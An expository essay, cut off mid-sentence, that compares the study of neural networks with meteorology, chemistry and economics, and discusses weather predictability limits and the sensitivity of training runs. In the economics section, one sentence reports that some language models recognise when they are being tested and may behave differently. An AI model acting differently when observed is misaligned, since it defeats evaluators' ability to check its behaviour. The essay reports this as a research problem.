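# Meteorology, chemistry and economics as models for a science of neural networks

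## What would it mean for the study of neural networks to resemble another science?

Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots, image generators, machine translation and other products sold as artificial intelligence. Engineers set up a process that adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the program does well on examples, rather than writing its rules themselves, and no one can fully explain how the resulting program works. Researchers who try to explain it disagree about what kind of science their work will become, and most compare it to physics or biology. Meteorology, chemistry and economics have each faced part of the same difficulty, and they are less familiar but possibly better models.

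### Networks, training and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) gives the standard notation, $f_\theta(x)$. Here $x$ is the input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text turned into numbers, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers, most of which researchers call weights, that determine the output for each input. The name "neural" comes from an old comparison with nerve cells, but the function consists of simple mathematical operations, one layer after another. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights.

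Training sets the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, so that lower is better. The basic training rule, gradient descent, is one line long:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

The weights after step $t$ are $\theta^{(t)}$. The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction where a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the rule moves the weights the opposite way. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

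A network with a single weight is enough to show how training works. The network multiplies its input by $w$, and its one training example pairs the input 2 with the correct output 6. The loss is the squared error, $(2w-6)^2$. At $w = 1$ the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves $w$ to 2.6 and cuts the loss to 0.64. The second step moves $w$ to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large language model repeats this arithmetic, with refinements, on an enormous number of weights and examples.

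A training run is one complete execution of the training procedure from a given starting point, data order and set of hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose beforehand, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. The computer usually draws the initial weights and shuffles the examples at random, and a number called the random seed fixes those choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights, though the networks may not be very different. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, collect evidence that large models trained from different seeds tend to form similar internal representations, meaning similar patterns in the intermediate numbers that the layers pass along. They add that researchers have no single way to measure this similarity, and that the apparent convergence depends heavily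 on the measure used.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not tested in. Untested situations are the hard part. The functions $3x$, $x+4$ and $x^2+2$ all give 6 when $x$ is 2, so all three have zero loss on the example above, but at $x = 10$ they give 30, 14 and 102. An engineer who checks only the training example cannot tell which function she has. Similarly, she cannot tell from a low loss on a trillion words how a model will respond to its first unusual request. Daniel Kunin, one of the paper's two lead writers, compared training with civil engineering in an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supported the research. Bridge designers design the bridge itself, but people who design a training run design a process that produces the model, so their choices affect the model only indirectly.

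### Open to inspection, and still not understood

With the three toy functions, the engineer could read the formula. She has the formula of a large network too. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing about the learning process is hidden. Researchers know the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, and they can record every weight and gradient at every step. Few sciences have that kind of access. The obstacle, they say, is the complexity of the process. Each weight's gradient depends on the other weights, the update is nonlinear, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data, which shape every step.

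Anyone with a language model's weights and enough time could calculate by hand how it will answer any one prompt. But to find out by calculation whether any prompt would elicit instructions for making a poison, they would have to try prompts, and there are far more of them than anyone can try.

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical form it takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) apply this scheme to neural networks in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They say the physical form is almost completely known, down to each multiplication, while the other two questions remain largely open. They compare this to a biologist knowing the exact reactions in every cell of a body. This reverses the usual order of science, in which physicists,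 for example, observe a phenomenon and then look for its equations. People who study networks start with the equations and still have to observe how the networks behave.

That matters for alignment because watching what models do is slow and always incomplete. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post about research on its Claude models, Anthropic says it does not understand how its models do most of what they do. One reason it gives for wanting to understand them is to check that they do what the company intends.

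### The usual choice: physics, biology or psychology

Simon and colleagues expect the science of neural networks to resemble physics. They compare learning to the motion of a body under a force. The weights move through a space with one dimension per weight, and the gradient acts as the force. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", after classical and statistical mechanics. It would describe the training process and its coarse, aggregate results, and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute.

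They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is on its way.

1. **Some simplified networks are exactly solvable.** If one strips out the nonlinear operations, the equations of training can yield to pen and paper. Saxe and co-authors showed in 2014 that such a network picks up the strongest pattern in its data first and the weaker ones later, and ordinary networks often behave in a similar way.
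2. **Taking a quantity to infinity simplifies the mathematics.** Physicists derive the gas law by imagining infinitely many particles. Theorists of learning imagine infinitely wide layers, and find two regimes: a "lazy" one, in which the internal representations hardly change, and a "rich" one, in which the network forms new ones.
3. **Simple laws hold for large-scale quantities.** The loss falls as a power law in the amount of computation, data and weights. Nobody can yet derive the exponents in advance across realistic settings.
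4. **Theorists can disentangle the hyperparameters.** A method called maximal update parameterization gives the rule by which the learning rate should change with width, so that engineers can tune a small model and carry the setting over to a large one.
5. **Different systems behave alike.** Two image generators with different architectures produce nearly the same pictures when they start from the same random noise.

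The one-weight network also helps explain a second law from the third line. The curvature of that network's loss is 8, so any learning rate above 2/8, or 0.25, makes each step overshoot by more than the one before, and training diverges. In a real network, the curvature changes as the weights move. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that, when each step uses the whole dataset, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction climbs to about $2/\eta$, the edge of instability for learning rate $\eta$, and then hovers there. Theorists can explain the hovering fairly well, but they cannot yet explain the climb in realistic networks.

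Physics is an older model for the study of neural networks. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, Ganguli (2026) notes that John Hopfield based his 1982 model of memory on an analogy with magnets. Ganguli also compares a network's loss to the energy of a physical system with billions of particles, which helps explain why training does not get stuck. At a local minimum the loss must rise in every direction, and with a billion directions that is very improbable unless the loss is already near its lowest value.

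The biological alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the internal parts and computations that produce a network's behaviour. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares the training algorithm to evolution, since both are simple processes with intricate results, and compares interpretability tools to a microscope. In one case, the researchers studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal features representing Texas as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they suppressed those features and switched on the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence about how the model handled one sentence, but the researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the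 prompts they tried, and they say that even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Simon and colleagues propose three complementary levels for studying neural networks. Learning mechanics is the physics, interpretability is the biology, and above both is a psychology that studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals. Alignment belongs mostly to the psychology, which is the level farthest from the equations of learning mechanics.

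Simon does not insist on the physics label. He told Imbue that there is no more reason in principle for a physics of deep learning than for a pharmacology of it, and that the label describes where the questions have led. A sceptical reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* thinks the case for some theory is stronger than the case for a useful one. The reviewer counts the scaling rules for hyperparameters as the one notable practical result, but one that people could have found by experiment or from toy models. The reviewer also points out that learning mechanics does not try to recover the algorithm that any particular network has learned. That last objection seems right, and it matters most for alignment, because people who deploy a model want to know about that model.

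### Three fields in between

Meteorology is the science of the atmosphere, and its best-known product is the weather forecast. Forecasters know the equations for the motion, heat and moisture of air, and use computers to solve them forward in time from today's measurements. Small errors in those measurements grow until the forecast is no better than the long-run average for the season. For daily weather this takes roughly two weeks, a limit called the predictability horizon. Forecasters therefore state probabilities, and learn within days how good they were. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the weather as an example of a system that a scientist would like to understand, predict and perhaps steer.

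Quantum mechanics supplies the equation that governs the electrons in every molecule, but chemists can solve it exactly only for the very simplest cases. They rely instead on their own concepts, such as bonds and acidity, many of which are older than quantum mechanics, and on making and testing substances. Philosophers call the derivation of one science's laws from those of a more basic one reduction, and chemistry is a standard example of a field that thrives even though its reduction is incomplete. Neural networks are similar in that they have a complete low-level theory and useful higher-level regularities that nobody derived from it. Critics within machine learning have instead compared their field to alchemy.

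Economics studies how people and firms produce, trade and choose. It has no basic equation comparable to the laws of motion, and economists can seldom rerun a recession with one thing changed. A particular difficulty is that the people they study change their behaviour in response to what they learn. If a central bank relies on a past relation between inflation and employment, firms and workers may come to expect its policy and act differently, so that the relation no longer holds. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. The study of neural networks now has a similar problem, because some language models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently when they do.

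### Five questions, and three kinds of likeness

Five questions make the fields comparable with one another and with the study of networks.

- Do researchers know the basic laws? Meteorologists and chemists do, economists do not, and people who study networks know theirs exactly.
- How far ahead can they predict? The answer depends on the quantity. The scaling laws forecast a large model's loss quite well, which is a long way from forecasting what the model will do.
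- Can they experiment cheaply? Small networks cost little to train, and anyone can copy a finished one. A single run of a very large model costs too much to repeat at will.
- How often do they find out whether a prediction was right? A forecaster who is wrong about tomorrow knows it tomorrow. A field that gets its answers once in a decade, or only after a disaster, learns more slowly however clever its members are.
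- Does the object react to being studied? Air and molecules do not respond to a published forecast, and people do.

An analogy between two sciences can mean that they study similar objects, that the same methods work in both, or that one can expect the same kind of success as the other. People confuse these claims, but one can be true when another is false. The same method can work on very different objects. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay in favour of the physics approach, notes that statistical mechanics, invented for gases, has found uses in the study of bird flocks and financial markets. Conversely, brains and artificial networks are at least loosely alike, yet neuroscientists cannot record everything in a brain, as network researchers routinely do in a network.

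Simon and colleagues find that the tools of learning mechanics closely match those of physics, and extrapolate from this to a unifying theory. The tools do match, but other sciences use them too. Economists also build small solvable models, take limits (often a market with infinitely many traders) and find regularities in aggregate data, and nobody would call the result a mechanics. The five lines of evidence therefore show that theorists can make progress on neural networks, but not how far that progress will go.

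It also matters what one wants to predict. A commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* objected that alignment failures are probably narrow, such as one oddly worded request that gets past a model's safeguards, and that a theory which averages over millions of weights will miss them. Meteorologists have the same limitation, since they can say how warm Paris is in an average July but not whether it will rain there on the fourteenth of next July.

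## Why can weather not be forecast beyond about two weeks?

Tide tables are about as accurate several years ahead as they are a week ahead, but weather forecasts get worse with each extra day until they reach the predictability horizon. Ignorance of the laws cannot explain the difference, because meteorologists know the equations for air about as well as oceanographers know those for the tides.

### How a computer forecasts the weather

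The laws are old physics. Newton's second law relates the acceleration of a parcel of air to the forces on it, and other equations keep account of mass, heat and moisture. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, described in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963) how to get from such laws to a calculation. In principle the atmosphere is a finite number of molecules, each with its own equation of motion, but nobody can solve that many equations. Meteorologists therefore treat air as a continuous fluid, with a velocity, density and pressure at every point. A computer cannot store a value for every point either, so it keeps values for a grid of points. This leaves a long list of numbers, $X_1$ to $X_M$, which describe the whole state of the model atmosphere, and one equation for the rate of change of each:

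$$\frac{dX_i}{dt} = F_i(X_1,\dots,X_M)$$

The simplest way to move forward in time is to multiply each rate by a short interval $\Delta t$ and add the result to the present value. Lorenz used a more accurate version. It takes a trial step, works out the rates again at the far end, and then makes the real step with the average of the two rates:

$$X_i(t+\Delta t) = X_i(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F_i^{\text{now}} + F_i^{\text{trial}}\right]\Delta t$$

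If the temperature at a grid point is rising by 2 degrees an hour now and by 1 degree an hour after the trial step, the model raises it by 1.5 degrees over the hour. The computer repeats this, in much shorter steps, until the simulation reaches next week.

Nothing in the procedure is random, so a forecast can go wrong only if the starting numbers are wrong or the equations on the grid differ from those of real air. The starting numbers contain errors because nobody measures the wind at every grid point. In 2019 the main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had grid points about 9 km apart. Most individual clouds are smaller than that, so the model can only estimate their combined effect.

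### Lorenz in 1963: nearby states separate

Lorenz wanted to know what happens to a small error in the starting numbers when the equations are perfect. His argument applies to any system that stays within bounds, as the weather does. Such a system must eventually come back very close to an earlier state. If it were stable, meaning that two courses that start close together stay close, it would then follow almost the same course as before and keep repeating itself. A system that never settles into repetition therefore cannot be stable, and two states "differing by imperceptible amounts" may end up very far apart.

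The proof does not rule out long-range forecasting for flows whose stability fades with time. Lorenz thought it implausible that the atmosphere was such a flow, because long-range forecasting would then become harder over time.

He also needed an example, since the theorem would be empty if such flows did not exist. He took a layer of fluid heated from below and reduced it to three equations:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \sigma(Y-X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = X(r-Z)-Y, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY-bZ$$

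$X$ measures how fast the fluid turns over, $Y$ measures the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and $Z$ measures how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line. The constants $\sigma$, $r$ and $b$ describe the fluid, its heating and its shape. The products $XZ$ and $XY$ appear because the moving fluid carries heat with it. When Lorenz solved the equations numerically, every solution was unstable and almost none repeated.

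### How long a forecast lasts

The 1963 paper does not give a number of days. Meteorologists get one by running a model twice from slightly different states. The difference between the two runs is the error a forecaster would make by starting from one state when the other was correct (Lorenz, 1982). While the difference is small, it doubles at regular intervals. The 1963 theory does not determine the length of the interval, and Lorenz (1975) recalled that the first ideas about how fast predictability decays came from running very simple models. The error grows more slowly as it becomes large, and it stops growing when the forecast is no better than guesswork, which meteorologists call saturation.

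If the starting error is $e$, the saturation error is $E$ and the doubling time is $d$, then the error reaches $E$ after a time

$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

If the error doubles every 2 days and saturates at 64 times its starting size, it saturates after six doublings, so the horizon is 12 days. If a country halved the starting error by spending heavily on satellites, the error would take one more doubling to saturate, and the horizon would move to 14 days. Reaching 24 days would require reducing the original starting error by a factor of 64.

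*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the limit to a global model of the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, errors double 2.8 times in two weeks, so an error that starts at about a seventh of its saturation level reaches saturation in that time.

According to the formula, halving the error always extends the forecast by another $d$ days, however small the error already is. Long forecasts would therefore be difficult but possible.

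### Lorenz in 1969: a limit that better measurements cannot remove

More accurate measurements extend a forecast by less if small errors grow faster than large ones. In a 1972 talk, printed in *The Butterfly Effect* (2020), Lorenz said that errors in fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. These errors cause errors in the coarser structure, which after a day or so grow as if they had been there from the start. Lorenz called this step less firmly established than the others. If it is right, halving the error in the fine structure extends the useful forecast by only hours or less.

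In a 1969 paper, Lorenz proposed that certain fluids with many scales of motion, although strictly deterministic, are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two states that differ by a small observational error become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and reducing the error can extend that time only up to a limit. Tim Palmer argued in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Physics Today) that this is what Lorenz meant by the butterfly effect. Lorenz's three equations of 1963 cannot show this limit, because they do not describe how motions of different sizes interact.

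The reason for a finite limit is that the gains from better measurement shrink. Suppose an error in features of one size takes a certain time to spoil features twice as large. In turbulent air below a few hundred kilometres, wind speed differences grow with the cube root of distance, so an eddy (a swirl of air) half as wide turns over in about 0.63 of the time. Assume, for the sake of the sum, that the last and largest step takes five days. A network of instruments that sees only the largest features then gives five days. Each halving of the smallest feature it can see adds 0.63 times as much as the halving before:

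$$5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.25 + 0.8 + \dots = \frac{5}{1-0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}$$

After four halvings the forecast lasts about 12.2 days, and all further halvings together add about 1.3. The five days is an invented figure, so the total should not impress anyone. The shrinking is what matters, because any ratio below 1 gives a finite sum. (Friction smooths out air motions smaller than about a millimetre, so strictly the series stops there. Beyond that point each further halving of the error buys a fraction of a second.)

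If the ratio is exactly 1, each halving adds the same amount of forecast time and the earlier formula applies, with no limit. This is roughly the case for weather systems thousands of kilometres across, where wind energy falls off more steeply with decreasing size. The finite limit therefore depends on which kind of turbulence the atmosphere has, and critics have attacked Lorenz's model on this point. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports the main objection, that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but stressed results for an energy distribution that does not belong with them. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) goes further and argues that in two-dimensional flow the interaction of many scales can make large motions more predictable. This is a fair point about two-dimensional flow, but thunderstorms are three-dimensional.

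Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied two winter storms using ensembles, which are sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points. They found the largest starting errors at the longest wavelengths. Large weather systems contain so much energy that a tiny percentage error in one does as much harm as getting a small one completely wrong. Better knowledge of the large systems may therefore help today's forecasters more than better knowledge of clouds, even if Lorenz was right about the ultimate limit.

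### Practical and intrinsic limits

The practical limit is how far ahead forecasters can predict the weather with the instruments and models they have. The intrinsic limit is how far ahead they could predict it with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect knowledge of the atmosphere's starting state. Nobody can run the atmosphere twice, so every estimate of the intrinsic limit comes from a model or an indirect argument.

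*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known modern estimate. The study ran ensembles with ECMWF's 9-km global model and "identical twins" with a 3-km American global model. Identical twins are two runs of the same model from nearly the same state, one of which is treated as the real weather. Both runs use the same equations, so there is no model error.

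According to *Predictability limit*, Penn State's account of the study, forecasts for the middle latitudes were reliable for nine to ten days and could be extended by another four to five. *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"* (2020), a later defence of the study, states that this would require a starting error one tenth of today's and a nearly perfect model. Cutting the error tenfold means halving it 3.3 times, so a gain of five days implies an effective doubling time of about 1.5 days. If the doubling time were constant, another tenfold cut would add another five days. Zhang and colleagues concluded instead that the limit is about two weeks, which makes sense only if each further cut adds less time, as Lorenz thought.

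Other twin experiments, with models fine enough to represent thunderstorms, gave somewhat longer limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. These are still limits of models, which could all share a mistake even on a finer grid.

### A search for better starting states

Neural networks have recently made a different kind of test possible. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours from now from its current state and its state six hours ago. It then uses its own prediction as input for the next step, and can repeat this to forecast any number of days ahead. Google DeepMind trained its 36.7 million weights on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

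In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington asked whether a better starting state exists, and left aside whether anyone could measure it. They left GraphCast's weights alone and applied gradient descent to the starting state $x$:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the difference between the forecast and the weather that followed. The method requires that later weather as an input, so nobody can forecast with it. But if the search finds an initial state that gives a successful 30-day forecast, and if GraphCast behaves like the atmosphere, then a two-week limit on all forecasts cannot be right.

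They ran the search for 732 starting times in 2020. This reduced the ten-day error by an average of 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 cases, run with more precise arithmetic, forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard until day 27.5 and were measurably better than the unadjusted ones until day 33. The changes to the starting state were no larger than typical errors in such data. On average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, the large loop in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Balloon measurements also suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak.

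Even if this result is correct, it does not imply that 30-day forecasts are possible. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of slightly different states, the difference between the states doubled about once a day. By the formula above, a 30-day forecast would then need a starting error of about one part in $2^{30}$, or one in a billion. No weather station measures that accurately. An ordinary 32-bit number carries only about seven significant digits, which is probably why Vonich and Hakim needed more precise arithmetic.

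### Does GraphCast have butterflies?

One objection is that GraphCast may lack the process that makes the limit finite. In physics-based models, smaller starting errors grow faster at first, which is why each halving of the error adds less forecast time in Lorenz's calculation. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested another learned model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, in 2023 and found that the growth rate did not depend on the size of the error. Such a model follows the simple doubling formula, so reducing the starting error can extend its forecasts without limit. Long predictability in it would be unsurprising and would tell us little about the atmosphere.

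Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues confirmed the finding in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) and explained it convincingly. They trained networks on a toy atmosphere, also due to Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and had no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at every step had rapid error growth much like the real system's, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. The same trade-off appeared between versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version was skilful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the 1-hour version, whose errors grew much more like those of a physics-based model. The networks seem to learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without learning how errors spread between them,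 so they forecast well but are poor evidence about the limits of forecasting.

Newer networks, which produce a range of possible outcomes, may have the same defect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's ensemble over five days from one starting date in June 2021. Errors moved to larger scales as they should, but Chen and colleagues concluded that the networks had difficulty reproducing the fast early growth at small scales. The evidence for this is limited, because at wavelengths of about 400 km three of the four networks started with as much spread as the real atmosphere allows, and only the fourth network's spread could grow.

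Vonich and Hakim had a good answer to the objection. They had checked their forecasts against the record of the actual weather, whereas a twin experiment checks a model only against itself. If small errors really scrambled the large weather systems within two weeks, no starting state should have kept GraphCast close to the real weather for a month, whatever the model's faults. On this view, small-scale errors have only a weak effect on the large scales, so GraphCast's failure to reproduce the butterfly effect matters little.

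This assumes that the search found a more accurate starting state, but it may instead have found one whose errors cancel GraphCast's. Starting from the adjusted states reduced Pangu-Weather's error at day four by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so at least part of the gain did not carry over to a different model.

The follow-up paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), kept the starting state fixed and searched for small changes to GraphCast's weights, separately for each of 36 starting dates. Over ten days, adjusting only the starting state cut the error by 79%, adjusting only the weights cut it by 76%, and adjusting both cut it by 80%. Adjusting the weights afresh for every day of the forecast cut it by 87%. Because changing the starting state and changing the model reduce the error by about as much, the search cannot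 show which of them was wrong.

Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starting states alone cut GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% before, and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 14% before. The improvement that both models share is more likely to come from real corrections, and it is much smaller than the original result. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day forecasts are evidence for a longer intrinsic limit. Two weeks or slightly more is still the best estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes.

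### What remains predictable

Some features of the weather can be predicted further ahead than the details. If forecasters average all the members of an ensemble, the features the members disagree on cancel out and the ones they share remain. Roberto Buizza and Martin Leutbecher found in 2015 that ensemble forecasts had some skill up to about 23 days ahead. But the average is vaguer than a single forecast. If fifty members predict different storms, averaging blurs them together.

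Slow patterns last longer too. The Madden-Julian Oscillation is a large disturbance that moves slowly eastward across the tropics and influences hurricanes and heatwaves elsewhere. According to *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025), it is hard to predict three to four weeks ahead even with the best models, and a neural network that corrects their forecasts extends their skill by two to eight days. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to forecast only the slowly varying parts of the weather from two weeks to two months ahead, a range forecasters call the "predictability desert". It did about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. They argue that ordinary learned models do badly at this range largely because their training rewards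 them for predicting details that nobody can predict.

Beyond about two weeks, only the statistics of the weather can be predicted, such as how warm July usually is, how often it rains and how strong the winds get. These hardly depend on the starting state of the atmosphere, because sunlight, the oceans and the Earth's rotation determine them. Climate projection relies on this.

A model that forecasts next week's weather well can still get the climate's statistics wrong. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine learned weather models for a simulated year. Some became numerically unstable, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some stopped following the seasons.

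## Is neural network training chaotic like the weather?

A training run has the same form as a weather forecast, in that a computer repeatedly applies a fixed rule to a long list of numbers. Lorenz's question of whether small errors change the outcome therefore applies to training too. A slight change to one weight can make a run end somewhere else, but mainly if the change comes very early, and runs that end in different places usually perform about equally well on average.

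### Copying a network and disturbing the copy

Two runs with different seeds differ in both initial weights and data order, so comparing them does not show which difference mattered. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle and colleagues trained one network for a while, made two copies, and continued training each with its own random data order and random alterations of the images. According to the survey *Model Merging* (2026), they found that copies of standard vision networks end up in the same region if they are made after a point early in training. Fort and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2020, and found that after an initial chaotic phase, a linear approximation describes the rest of training well.

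In these experiments, each copy kept receiving new randomness until the end, so the results could not show whether training amplifies a single small disturbance or the copies diverged because they were disturbed repeatedly. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) removed the repeated disturbances. Its experiment has five steps.

1. Choose a network's starting weights, either random ones or those of an already trained network.
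2. Train the network up to step $t$.
3. Make two copies and add a small random change to the weights of one.
4. Train both copies to the end with the same data in the same order, on hardware set to give exactly repeatable arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart the two networks are.

When they skipped the change in step 3, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end must come from that change.

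### The loss barrier

The simplest measure of the gap is the distance between the two lists of weights, meaning the square root of the summed squared differences. But networks can have very different weights and still do the same thing. Kwok and colleagues therefore also used the loss barrier, which tests whether the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss. If $\theta_T$ and $\theta'_T$ are the final weights of the two copies and $\ell$ is the loss on the training data, the barrier is

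$$B = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta_T+(1-\alpha)\theta'_T\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta_T)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta'_T)\Big]$$

The first term is the loss of a blend, a network in which each weight is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the two originals. The other terms subtract the same weighted average of the two original losses. If the blends do as well as the originals, the barrier is about zero and the two networks lie in the same valley of the loss landscape. A high barrier means a ridge separates them.

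Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its one training example again pairs the input 2 with the output 6. The weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have zero loss. The blend halfway between them is (2, 2), which gives 8 instead of 6, so its loss is 4 and the barrier is 4. But both original networks compute $3x$ for every input $x$, so a barrier between two networks doesn't show that they behave differently.

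### One weight is enough, if it changes early

Kwok and colleagues ran most of their tests on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. At the start of training, a change of 0.01% of the size of the initial weights produced a large barrier. They then changed fewer and fewer weights, down to a single one out of about a million, and the copies still ended in different valleys. That change was much smaller than the noise that ordinary hardware adds when it isn't set to do repeatable arithmetic. So rerunning the same code with the same seed on such hardware can presumably also lead to a different valley.

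The sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125 of 25,000, produced much lower barriers. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

Some choices made early training less sensitive. One was a longer warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises gradually, and another was a wider network with fewer layers. Together they lowered the barriers further but did not eliminate them. (The paper's main text and appendix give opposite effects for batch size and weight decay, two other common settings, so it settles nothing about those.)

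Image classifiers that had trained for a long time on one set of photographs were very hard to disturb when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned them on another. (Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller or more specialised set of examples.) The results for language models were mixed. The researchers fine-tuned versions of BERT, a Google language model, that had already trained for 20,000, 200,000 or 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most training had the highest barriers. OLMo, an open model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with longer training when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suspect that the models had fitted their original data too closely and become brittle, but they did not test this, and they averaged each fine-tuning result over only two runs.

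### Does the gap grow exponentially?

Chaos in the strict sense requires more than two runs ending apart. The distance between them must grow exponentially while it is small, as errors do in Lorenz's equations. The training rule shows when this can happen. Take two copies that differ by a small amount $\delta$ in a direction in which the loss has curvature $c$. Their gradients differ by $c\,\delta$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the gap to

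$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta c)\,\delta_t$$

The one-weight network from the first section has a curvature of 8. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, each step multiplies the gap between two training runs by 0.2, so runs that start at weights of 1 and 1.01 are only 0.0004 apart after two steps. The gap grows only if the curvature is above $2/\eta$ or is negative, as it is near the top of a hill in the loss.

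At the edge of stability, the sharpest curvature of the loss hovers near $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each step then multiplies the gap between two nearby training runs by about −1 in the sharpest direction, so the gap changes sign without growing or shrinking much. Training is therefore on the border of instability in that direction, but it need not be chaotic.

With a large enough learning rate, training can be chaotic. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using the whole dataset at every step so that there was no randomness. They changed each starting weight by at most one part in a hundred million. At a learning rate of 10, far above normal, the gap between the original and altered networks grew exponentially for about 30 steps,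 roughly doubling at each step on average, and then levelled off. The network could still learn under these conditions, and it reached 90% accuracy fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, near the point where training became fully sensitive to small changes in the starting weights. At small learning rates they found no exponential growth.

Using ordinary settings, Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in ResNet-20 and did not find it, either in the distance between the weights or in the barrier. The curves for large and small disturbances were almost indistinguishable. In one of their fine-tuning settings, disturbances of 0.001% and 1% left the final weights 39.4 and 40.4 apart, and the barrier was zero both times. In a weather model with a constant doubling time, an error a thousand times smaller would extend the forecast by about ten doubling times. Here it made almost no difference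 by the end of the run. Perhaps the gap grows very fast at first and reaches its ceiling before anyone measures it, or perhaps the size of the training steps sets the distance. Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

Lorenz's 1963 argument assumes a system that keeps returning close to earlier states, so it does not apply to training, where a run mostly descends the loss once and then stops. Ordinary training is better described as sensitive at the start than as chaotic.

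### What differs between runs that end apart

The two-weight example shows that a barrier can separate networks that do exactly the same thing. This can happen in real networks because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm to reorder one copy's neurons to match the other's, and the barriers did not fall. The algorithm may have missed the right order, but they had other evidence of a real difference. Copies with higher barriers had less similar internal representations, and in ResNet-20 the average of two copies' outputs was more accurate the less alike the copies were, which suggests that they made different mistakes. All these networks classified between 88% and 90% of test images correctly.

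van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found the same combination in language models. They added nine new seeds to each of five models in the Pythia suite, with between 14 million and 410 million weights, which gave ten runs per size. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the way the training text was grouped into batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was nearly the same across seeds, and the models reached the main phases of learning at about the same steps. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, both of the largest size, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

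Agreement on individual questions was much weaker. They measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

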